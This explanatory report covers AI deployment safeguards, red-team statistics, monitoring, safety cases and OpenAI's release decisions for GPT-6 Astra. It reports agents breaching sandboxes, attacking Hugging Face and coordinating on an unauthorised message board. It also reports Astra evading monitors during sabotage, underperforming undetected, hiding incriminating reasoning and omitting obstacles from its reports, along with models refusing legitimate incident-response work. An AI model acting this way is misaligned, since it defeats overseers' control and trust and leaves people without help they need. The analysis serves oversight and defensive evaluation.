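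The approval step can also fail. If employees wrongly approve one in 40 false $2,000 claims, an attacker gains as much on average by requesting $2,000 as by taking a guaranteed $50. If employees make this mistake more often, the larger request yields more on average. Employees should see the order record as well as the agent's summary, because the injected text may have influenced the summary.

A refund limit doesn't protect customer data. An attacker could still use an injection to ask the agent for another customer's address. The shop should have its software open only the records of the customer who wrote in, so that the agent has no access to anyone else's. It should confirm the customer's identity with a login, because a sender's email address is easy to fake.

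### Dividing responsibility with the supplier

The shop depends on its supplier for some safeguards and has to provide others itself. Kressel and colleagues say that controls on AI services are typically "hybrid", with the provider responsible for some parts and the customer for the rest. The security plan should identify which company is responsible for each part, because each may otherwise assume that the other is handling it.

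| Criterion | Supplier's part | Deployer's part | What the deployer should verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Protects data on its own systems and follows the agreed rules on keeping and using it | Decides what data to send and which records the agent can open | Contract terms and account settings; whether one customer can obtain another's data |
| Money | Trains the model to resist injection | Sets limits and approvals in the payment service | Whether the limits hold when an attacker controls the model's output |
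| Availability | Keeps the model running | Limits usage and prepares a fallback | Whether staff can take over when the model is unavailable |
| Law | Meets its own duties and describes its model accurately | Meets the duties that come with its use of the model | What the product tells customers, and which decisions the law lets it automate |

A supplier's test results are useful for choosing between models, but they don't show that a product is safe, because the supplier tested its model with different tools, different instructions and probably different attacks. The shop has to test the complete agent with its own email system and payment service. It also has to check its own settings, since the supplier can't protect a payment credential that the shop has left in the agent's instructions.

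The contract should specify what happens to the customer emails that a shop sends to its model supplier. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the information is now part of the model. A shop that fine-tunes a model on old customer emails should therefore protect the new version as carefully as the emails. The shop also needs to know whether the supplier might train on the emails before it sends them.

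A supplier that promises 99.5% uptime can be unavailable for about 44 hours a year, during which the shop would receive around 36,500 emails. If the shop can't handle that backlog, it needs more staff, a second supplier, or a higher availability rating. The shop should also limit how much the agent can process for any one sender. DoD lists "cost harvesting" among the threats to deployed systems, and an attacker could run up the shop's bill with thousands of long emails.

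A deployer can't rely on blaming the model to avoid legal liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told a customer about claiming a reduced fare. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate him for the wrong information. A deployer might be able to recover money from its supplier under their contract, but the customer's claim is against the deployer.

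If the shop downloads a model and runs it itself, it also has to secure the servers, install updates, monitor for attacks and decide whether to trust the file. Kressel and colleagues warn that most organisations have little or no way to determine the risks of running a model that someone else trained. The shop can at least check that the file is the one the developer published, and run the model where it can reach only what it needs.

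Whichever arrangement it chooses, the shop should record the exact model version it tested. When DoD teams add a model to an approved system, they typically don't need a new authorisation, but they must check that the model doesn't introduce unacceptable risk. They add its source, training background, scan results and security test results to the system's file. The shop could do the same for supplier updates. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the shop needs to negotiate a fixed version or advance warning, or rely only on limits that would hold for any model.

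## Testing safeguards before launch

The fictional developer from the cyber example must check four requirements before it can sell access to its model, and no single test covers them all. The model must resist jailbreaks, investigators must catch campaigns spread over many accounts, nobody may copy the weights, and nothing may escape the sandbox.

OpenAI's old method of re-running capability tests with the safeguards switched on couldn't check even the first requirement. Suppose two models each answer only 2% of a set of plainly worded weapons questions because both have learned to refuse. A user can get past the first model's refusals with ten minutes of work on a role-playing prompt, but getting past the second's takes 100 hours. Both models get the same score, although the first is far easier to misuse. The score also doesn't measure safeguards that work outside the conversation, such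 as account bans and quick repairs.

### How many failed attacks are enough

A report that no attack succeeded means little unless it says how many attacks were tried. A filter that lets through 1% of attacks has only about a 5% chance of blocking 300 independent attacks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). If all 300 are blocked, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If they try only 30 and all are blocked, they can only say that it is below about 10%, because a filter that fails 10% of the time would still block all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

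When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. The fictional sandbox requirement of no escapes in 500 runs supports an escape rate below about 0.6%. The requirement for the weights, no successful theft in ten attempts, is much weaker because the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. That figure comes from the full calculation, since the approximation is inaccurate for samples this small. Supporting the 1% failure rate allowed in the risk budget would take about 300 attempts without a success, or about 475 if one attack succeeded.

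These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, and attacks on a filter rarely are. The 300 attacks might be ten tricks, each in 30 different wordings. If all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together, the testers have only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the attack success rate goes back up to 26%.

Attackers also learn which words trigger a refusal, change them and try again, so their 300th attempt is usually much better than their first. Once one of them finds a universal jailbreak, nearly every attempt succeeds, both for him and for anyone he shares it with. A percentage measured on a fixed set of prompts is little help in predicting when that will happen.

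Testers report hours of expert effort, but a total spread across many people isn't equivalent to one person working that long. The 3,000 hours of Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming average about seven per person if all 405 invited people took part. A useful report would include how long the most persistent tester worked, what that person knew about the safeguards, and what tools they had.

### Testing monitors and the people behind them

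To measure a monitor's detection rate, testers need examples of the behaviour it should catch. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. However, it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol, which accounts for part of the advantage. OpenAI's account gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how good the best monitor is.

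Prepared examples can't show how often a monitor misses something nobody thought of. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI looks for such cases by sending its reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that its activation probes classify as harmless. If the probes clear a million exchanges and the reviewer finds three real violations among the 50,000 it receives, the probes have missed roughly 60 in total (3 × 20). This check is sensible for common failures but poor for rare ones. If the million exchanges contained only ten violations, the sample would have a 60% chance of including none of them (0.95¹⁰). The reviewer may also miss the same things as the probes.

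False alarms can delay the response to a real problem. Diario TI says OpenAI has too many of them to run round-the-clock alerts for every kind of work. Only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at any hour. Most others are limited to working hours, and alerts are switched off for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If an alert came at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody saw it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay would be 63 hours. Tests should therefore measure the time from the agent's action until somebody pauses the job, not just how quickly the software flags the problem.

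Replaying a past incident tests detection on real behaviour. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack and said it believed the monitors' warning would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they reached outside services. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check. The replay also only tests detection when the monitors are running, which they weren't in July, so OpenAI needs a separate test of whether they cover every job they should.

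Developers can time their repairs in much the same way. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) recommend practising the response to a new danger before launch. For a jailbreak, the developer could give its repair team an attack the team hasn't seen and measure how long it takes to block it. Testers should then reword the attack, since a repair that stops only the original wording is of little use. They should also check that the filter hasn't started to refuse harmless requests more often.

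### Testing the barriers

In a penetration test, security experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The fictional team gives its testers an ordinary employee's login because it assumes a determined thief will eventually get one. The testers try to copy the weights, or a harmless stand-in file, and write down every route that gets them closer. The developer closes those routes and asks the testers to try again. With only ten attempts, the list of routes is probably more useful than the success rate.

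When OpenAI has its own models attack its training environments, the models also try to contact agents they should be isolated from. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents in the July attack coordinated for several days on an unauthorised shared message board. If the fictional team ran its 500 sandbox tests with one agent at a time, it would learn nothing about the danger of agents coordinating. And if agents could leave notes for later runs, the runs would no longer be independent.

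Claims about a model's alignment are harder to test than a network barrier. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests the model's alignment. Fixed tests are easy to repeat, so they are useful for comparing one model with the next. But models may recognise them, so it makes sense to combine them with other evidence.

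### What goes into a Safeguards Report

These results have to be combined before anyone can judge the release, and OpenAI does this in its Safeguards Report. The report must show which safeguards address which pathways, how well the safeguards work, what risk remains, and any notable limitations of the evidence. Models at High or Critical that can carry out long attacks without human direction also need a report on misalignment.

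If the fictional developer's safeguards just passed all four tests, its report might include this table:

| Pathway | Main safeguards | Test result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal group finds a jailbreak | Refusals and classifiers | The best jailbreak works on 1 of 20 tasks after 200 expert hours | What the same experts could do in 400 hours |
| The group spreads an attack over many accounts | Monitoring, identity checks and bans | Staff stop 9 of 10 campaigns in time | Staff who really stop only 6 in 10 would do this well about one time in 20 |
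| Someone copies the weights with an employee's login | Two-person approval, alarms and outbound limits | 0 of 10 attempts succeed | Up to 26% of attempts might succeed |
| The model leaves its sandbox | Virtual machines and network barriers | 0 escapes in 500 runs | Up to 0.6% of runs might end in an escape, or more if agents can help one another |

All four results meet their thresholds, but they aren't equally reassuring. A manager who saw only four passes would probably think the weights were as well protected as the sandbox. The last column is needed to correct that impression, but a team under pressure to launch has the least reason to write that column carefully.

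When a developer reuses a safeguard from an earlier deployment, the old test result may no longer apply, so the report should give the date of each test and the model used.

### From red-team hours to estimated risk

A Safeguards Report collects the evidence, and a safety case uses it to argue for a conclusion about the whole system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Once it is capable enough, the developer needs a control case, which relies on the safeguards.

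In the example that the AI Security Institute wrote with outside collaborators, Clymer and colleagues work out a detailed control case for an imaginary developer. The developer must show that its assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm each year. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

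Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). A curve for each red-teamer then shows how many requests they had gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work.

Account bans would make this test slow and erratic, so the developer tests them separately. It tells the red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. Another team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team couldn't use, such as buying a stolen identity.

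The developer now knows roughly how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. To turn this into risk, it estimates how long novices are willing to keep trying and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The risk in any situation is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from each success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how many novices persist for that long. The developer calculates *R* once with the guarded assistant available and once with no assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

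Safeguards reduce *p(t)* because part of the attacker's time goes into getting around them. Suppose a novice needs two months of evasion for every month of useful help. Three months with the guarded model then achieve as much as one month with the unguarded model. With invented numbers for 100 attempts a year, the calculation looks like this:

| How long the novice persists | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the guarded model |
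|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.13 | 1.7 | 0.45 |

The unguarded model adds 1.57 successful attacks a year (1.7 − 0.13), and the guarded one adds 0.32 (0.45 − 0.13). The safeguards therefore remove about 80% of the added risk, even though a patient attacker can get past them. If the developer's limit were 0.1 extra attacks a year, the guarded model would still fail.

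The ten most patient novices account for 0.2 of the remaining 0.32, so the developer would learn more about its biggest remaining problem from a few red-teamers working for months than from a large crowd working for a day. Partly for this reason, Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue after launch, with testers who can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers might.

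The developer also promises to correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices needed time to make use of their new full access. A month would be far too long if one answer, or a few days of help, were enough to cause the harm. Their method doesn't yet cover such fast threats.

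The safety case arranges all this under three main claims: the assistant can add serious risk only through the pathway the developer tested, the risk through that pathway will stay below the limit if the developer keeps its promises, and the safeguards will stay in place. Each claim divides into smaller ones with their own evidence. For example, the developer must show that its red-teamers are at least as capable as the attackers, so it hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company.

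Much of the remaining evidence is "expert assessment", including the estimates of how many novices will try and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues admit that theirs is a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Some of its assumptions are false, such as that an assistant affects risk only by saving time. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that overly cautious estimates will cause repeated false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

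One part of their argument has weakened since 2025. They assumed that a model would behave in testing as it does in use, partly because models then seemed unable to fake good behaviour reliably. OpenAI now tells developers to track how often their models recognise a test, so a new safety case would need measurements to support that assumption.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Clymer and colleagues wrote about a finished assistant, but OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 apply safety cases to an earlier stage, reinforcement learning. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. According to The Indian Express, they have three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

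## Deciding on release when requirements are met, missed or changed

Test results and safety cases inform a release decision, but a person still has to make it. The fictional cyber model passed all four of its tests, even though as many as 26% of attempts to steal its weights might succeed. One manager could reasonably launch it, while another could ask for 100 more attempts.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to launch and accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, reverse the decision or order a different course.

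Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the advisory group can't block a launch. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can decide without it. This keeps a slow or divided group from holding up an urgent decision, such as withdrawing a dangerous model. The arrangement also lets the chief executive choose the advisers and ignore their advice. Only the board committee can overrule the chief executive, so the committee needs to hear about any serious disagreement before the launch.

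OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive information, and can report a suspected breach of the framework.

By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but did not make clear which ones the group must see.

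The group also depends on other staff to prepare the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The available decisions

Whoever decides has more choices than yes or no:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
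|---|---|---|
| Release | The safeguards meet their requirements, and the decision-maker accepts the remaining risk | GPT-6 Astra for general use, September 2026 |
| Restrict access | Most of the danger comes from certain users or features | Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities |
| Delay | The team can fix the problem and will know when it has | Parts of Astra's development, August 2026 |
| Cancel | Nobody knows how to fix the model, or the repair would cost more than the model is worth | An unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack |
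| Change the criterion | The old one was wrong, or the threat has changed | Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 |

OpenAI deactivated the prototype after the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. The company had never planned to sell that model, so it gave up less than it would have by cancelling a finished product.

Changing a release criterion can let a failing model pass without any improvement to the model or its safeguards. The change may still be right, because people make mistakes when they write criteria. But the developer should be able to justify it without mentioning the model awaiting approval.

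### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed, restricted and released Astra within a month. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not "rule out" that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that the finding was preliminary, and OpenAI hadn't yet classified Astra as Critical.

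OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new requirements for isolation, monitoring and protection of the weights. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

The paused work had no fixed restart date. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers would have to wait as long as it took to bring their training runs up to the requirements. This was sensible, since a fixed date would have pressured engineers to declare the work finished. OpenAI restarted its largest paused run on 28 August.

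On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also took control of a computer when a hardened browser did no more than open a file, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

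OpenAI decided that its safeguards had to cover two pathways to severe harm:

| Pathway | What the safeguards must do | Main safeguards | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | Robustly prevent users from developing new attacks on hardened critical systems, or carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets | Refusal training, classifiers, stricter refusals for high-risk accounts, limited access | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol |
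| Unauthorised actions by the model | Rapidly detect and contain actions that could cause significant harm | Alignment training, monitoring of reasoning and actions, automatic stopping | Astra never tried to attack out-of-scope targets in one test, while Sol tried in 56% of runs |

The requirement covering unauthorised actions applied during development as well as after release. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

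At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. According to Forlini, the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. The company planned to admit more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", a phrase it didn't define. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a financial reason to decide that the calibration is right.

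Keeping the restrictions too tight is also dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help it respond to the attack and it had to use an open Chinese model instead. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI trained it to attack only the targets a researcher has permission to test.

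### How strong the evidence for Astra was

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. If each attempt independently succeeded at these rates, an attacker who tried five times would get past Astra's refusals at least once 36% of the time, and Sol's 93% of the time. The test measures only the model's refusals, so the classifiers and account checks should stop some of the remaining attempts.

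The comparison with Sol can't show that Astra's remaining risk is low enough. Sol was only at High, and a successful jailbreak of a Critical model could do much more damage. If jailbreaks succeeded a fifth as often but each did ten times as much harm, the total risk would double. To justify the release, OpenAI needed a result good enough for Astra's own abilities, but its announcement doesn't say what score Astra had to reach.

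OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with a "honeypot", a tempting target that a well-behaved model should leave alone. It gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been running before they attacked Hugging Face, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The safeguards didn't intervene in this test, so Astra's result is evidence about the model's own restraint.

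OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of test runs. Even with no attempts in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%. Astra might also have recognised the test, since Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as highly aware of when it is being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests of Astra by the AI Security Institute. The institute reported in September that an early version did sometimes attack out-of-scope targets in simulations with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

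In a simulation of more ordinary work, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is good progress, but it suggests that some of the problem remains.

The most worrying result from OpenAI's tests is that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during certain acts of sabotage. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could also do so undetected. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall.

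But monitoring is supposed to be the second layer of protection when alignment fails, and a misaligned model might try to evade it. OpenAI's legal framework provisionally places a model in the second of its three loss-of-control tiers if it can do complex work about as well as a human expert and reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. Evading some monitors when asked is a weaker ability, but it is close enough to that threshold that OpenAI should say what result would make it reconsider the release.

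### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch pointed out the missing standard at the time, and OpenAI then had nearly 16 months to write it before the Astra warning.

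It specified most of what is public after that warning:

| Date | What OpenAI specified | What happened to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | Stricter security controls and monitoring of all agentic use | Work that didn't meet the controls stopped |
| 18 August | Requirements for isolating code and networks, security testing and alert times | Many jobs and the largest run remained on hold |
| 28 August | Nothing new in public, but the requirements for the large run were in place | The large run restarted |
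| 1 September | The two pathways that safeguards must cover | OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | An alignment check that a model must pass before internal use | Release began |

OpenAI had therefore written substantial requirements before it released Astra, including some with time limits. But it hasn't published a complete Critical standard specifying how well each safeguard must work and against which attackers. The requirement to "robustly prevent" misuse, like the one to "sufficiently minimize", gives testers no passing score.

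OpenAI also didn't update the framework in time. Constantin reported that OpenAI had concluded by 18 August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, and OpenAI said that day that it would update it. Two weeks later, when OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, it still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version. It doesn't appear to have published a third version by late November.

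The legal framework that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May doesn't fill the gap. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and the legal framework only requires mitigations that sufficiently minimise the risk.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt is harder to judge, because it held back Astra's large training runs but continued smaller ones under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that the halt didn't yet apply, since it confirmed the Critical finding only on 1 September and had specified its safeguards by then.

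That argument doesn't fit well with the company's usual practice of acting as if a model has crossed any threshold it can't rule out. On a strict reading, all further development should have stopped on 7 August until a Critical standard existed.

The rule doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had an internal document with precise scores and deadlines. Even so, writing the standard so late was a mistake, because people who write a standard in the same weeks as they build the safeguards can easily end up describing whatever they have built.

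### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, four weeks after praising the previous version for staying within its authorised scope. Young (2026), in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*, reported that the model had fallen short on safety. ITPro reported that it hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected the release to be delayed.

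Restricting access was reasonable for GPT-6 Astra because much of the danger came from users who might exploit its hacking skills. It works less well for a model that exceeds its instructions. Even if a hospital or bank has been vetted and has good intentions, a model with access to its systems could still do something nobody authorised.

This decision is better evidence than the Astra launch that OpenAI's process can stop a product, because the company withheld a finished model despite having a planned release and competitors. It also shows why a developer can't reuse alignment results from an earlier version, such as 6.0's results for 6.1. Further training can make a model both more capable and less obedient.

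OpenAI said in November that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. By then the company had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the press reported GPT-6.1 Astra's withdrawal. OpenAI rated the new model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It was also the company's first external release to reach High in AI self-improvement.

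Zvi quotes the system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also found that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting their refusals for high-risk requests.

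Zvi argues that OpenAI is losing ground when a new model scores about the same as the last one, because the tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. He is probably right, although similar scores alone can't show how much ground it has lost. If "no worse than the last model" became the working criterion, the standard would stay the same while the possible harm grew. A developer should base the required result on the new model's abilities and access, and use the old model only as a comparison.

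### When a developer changes the criterion

OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor. Under its marginal-risk clause, it can do so if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
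- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason for the clause is that its safeguards do less good when attackers can use an unguarded model elsewhere. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes the clause as a response to competitive pressure. Both explanations can be true.

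Suppose an unguarded rival model adds two harmful events a year, and a careful developer's model adds 0.02. If the careful developer relaxes its safeguards and its model adds 0.1 instead, the total rises from 2.02 to 2.1, or 4%. The developer could plausibly say that this change isn't meaningful. But if four careful developers each relax their safeguards this way, the total rises from 2.08 to 2.4, or 15%. If the rival then repairs its model, the four relaxed models still add 0.4 events a year instead of 0.08.

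The conditions should therefore include a date for restoring the old safeguards, or at least for reviewing the change. The requirement to remain better than the competitor is a weak limit, since the competitor may have almost no safeguards. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its September announcement about Astra.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by excluding more insiders from the threats it covers. It launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections the same month. The company had a substantive argument about the threat, but the timing invites suspicion because the change made the standard easier to meet just before a launch.

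Anthropic may have been able to meet the old standard too. When a developer changes a criterion near a launch, it could settle this kind of doubt by publishing whether the model passes the new version and whether it would have passed the old one. If the results differ, readers will know that the change decided the release.

In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment, arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world "less safe", Axios reported. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt among the features these policies share, so Anthropic had given up something its field treated as normal.

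Anthropic's worry is reasonable if its absence would leave the most advanced work to careless companies. But a developer in a race can nearly always make this argument, so a pause commitment with that exception would apply only when pausing would put the developer at little disadvantage. Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay is close to such a commitment, because it depends partly on Anthropic having a clear lead.

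OpenAI's experience weakens the case against pausing unilaterally. It stopped some of its most valuable training for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days from September while its competitors carried on, and it was still releasing leading models in November. But these pauses were short and engineers could identify the repairs needed, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a developer had to stop for a year because nobody knew how to make the next model safe.

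Criteria can also become stricter. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its detailed analyses of whether it had reduced risks to manageable levels, so that they would also cover large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. Such a change can delay work that the old rule would have allowed, so a dishonest developer has much less to gain from it than from loosening a rule.

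### Outside pressure on the decision

Outsiders have good reason to want access if one company can write the criterion, judge the evidence and change the rules. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements that give four organisations access based on what each one's evaluation requires. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

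The terms for Apollo Research, for example, allow six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

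These terms should make it hard to suppress a bad result completely, though a cautious employee might still say less than they know. OpenAI describes the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent assessment of its safety controls. The evaluators can report that a safeguard is inadequate, but OpenAI still decides whether to release.

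California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Besides the 80 alleged incidents of "loss of control", Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company has an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro.

California still has to prove these allegations. The number of incidents means little without details of how serious each one was, and a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. The claim about OpenAI's culture is harder to test from outside, and the decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra support different conclusions about it. The most useful evidence would be the advisory group's recommendations, the dates leadership received them, and any cases where leadership went ahead against the advice.
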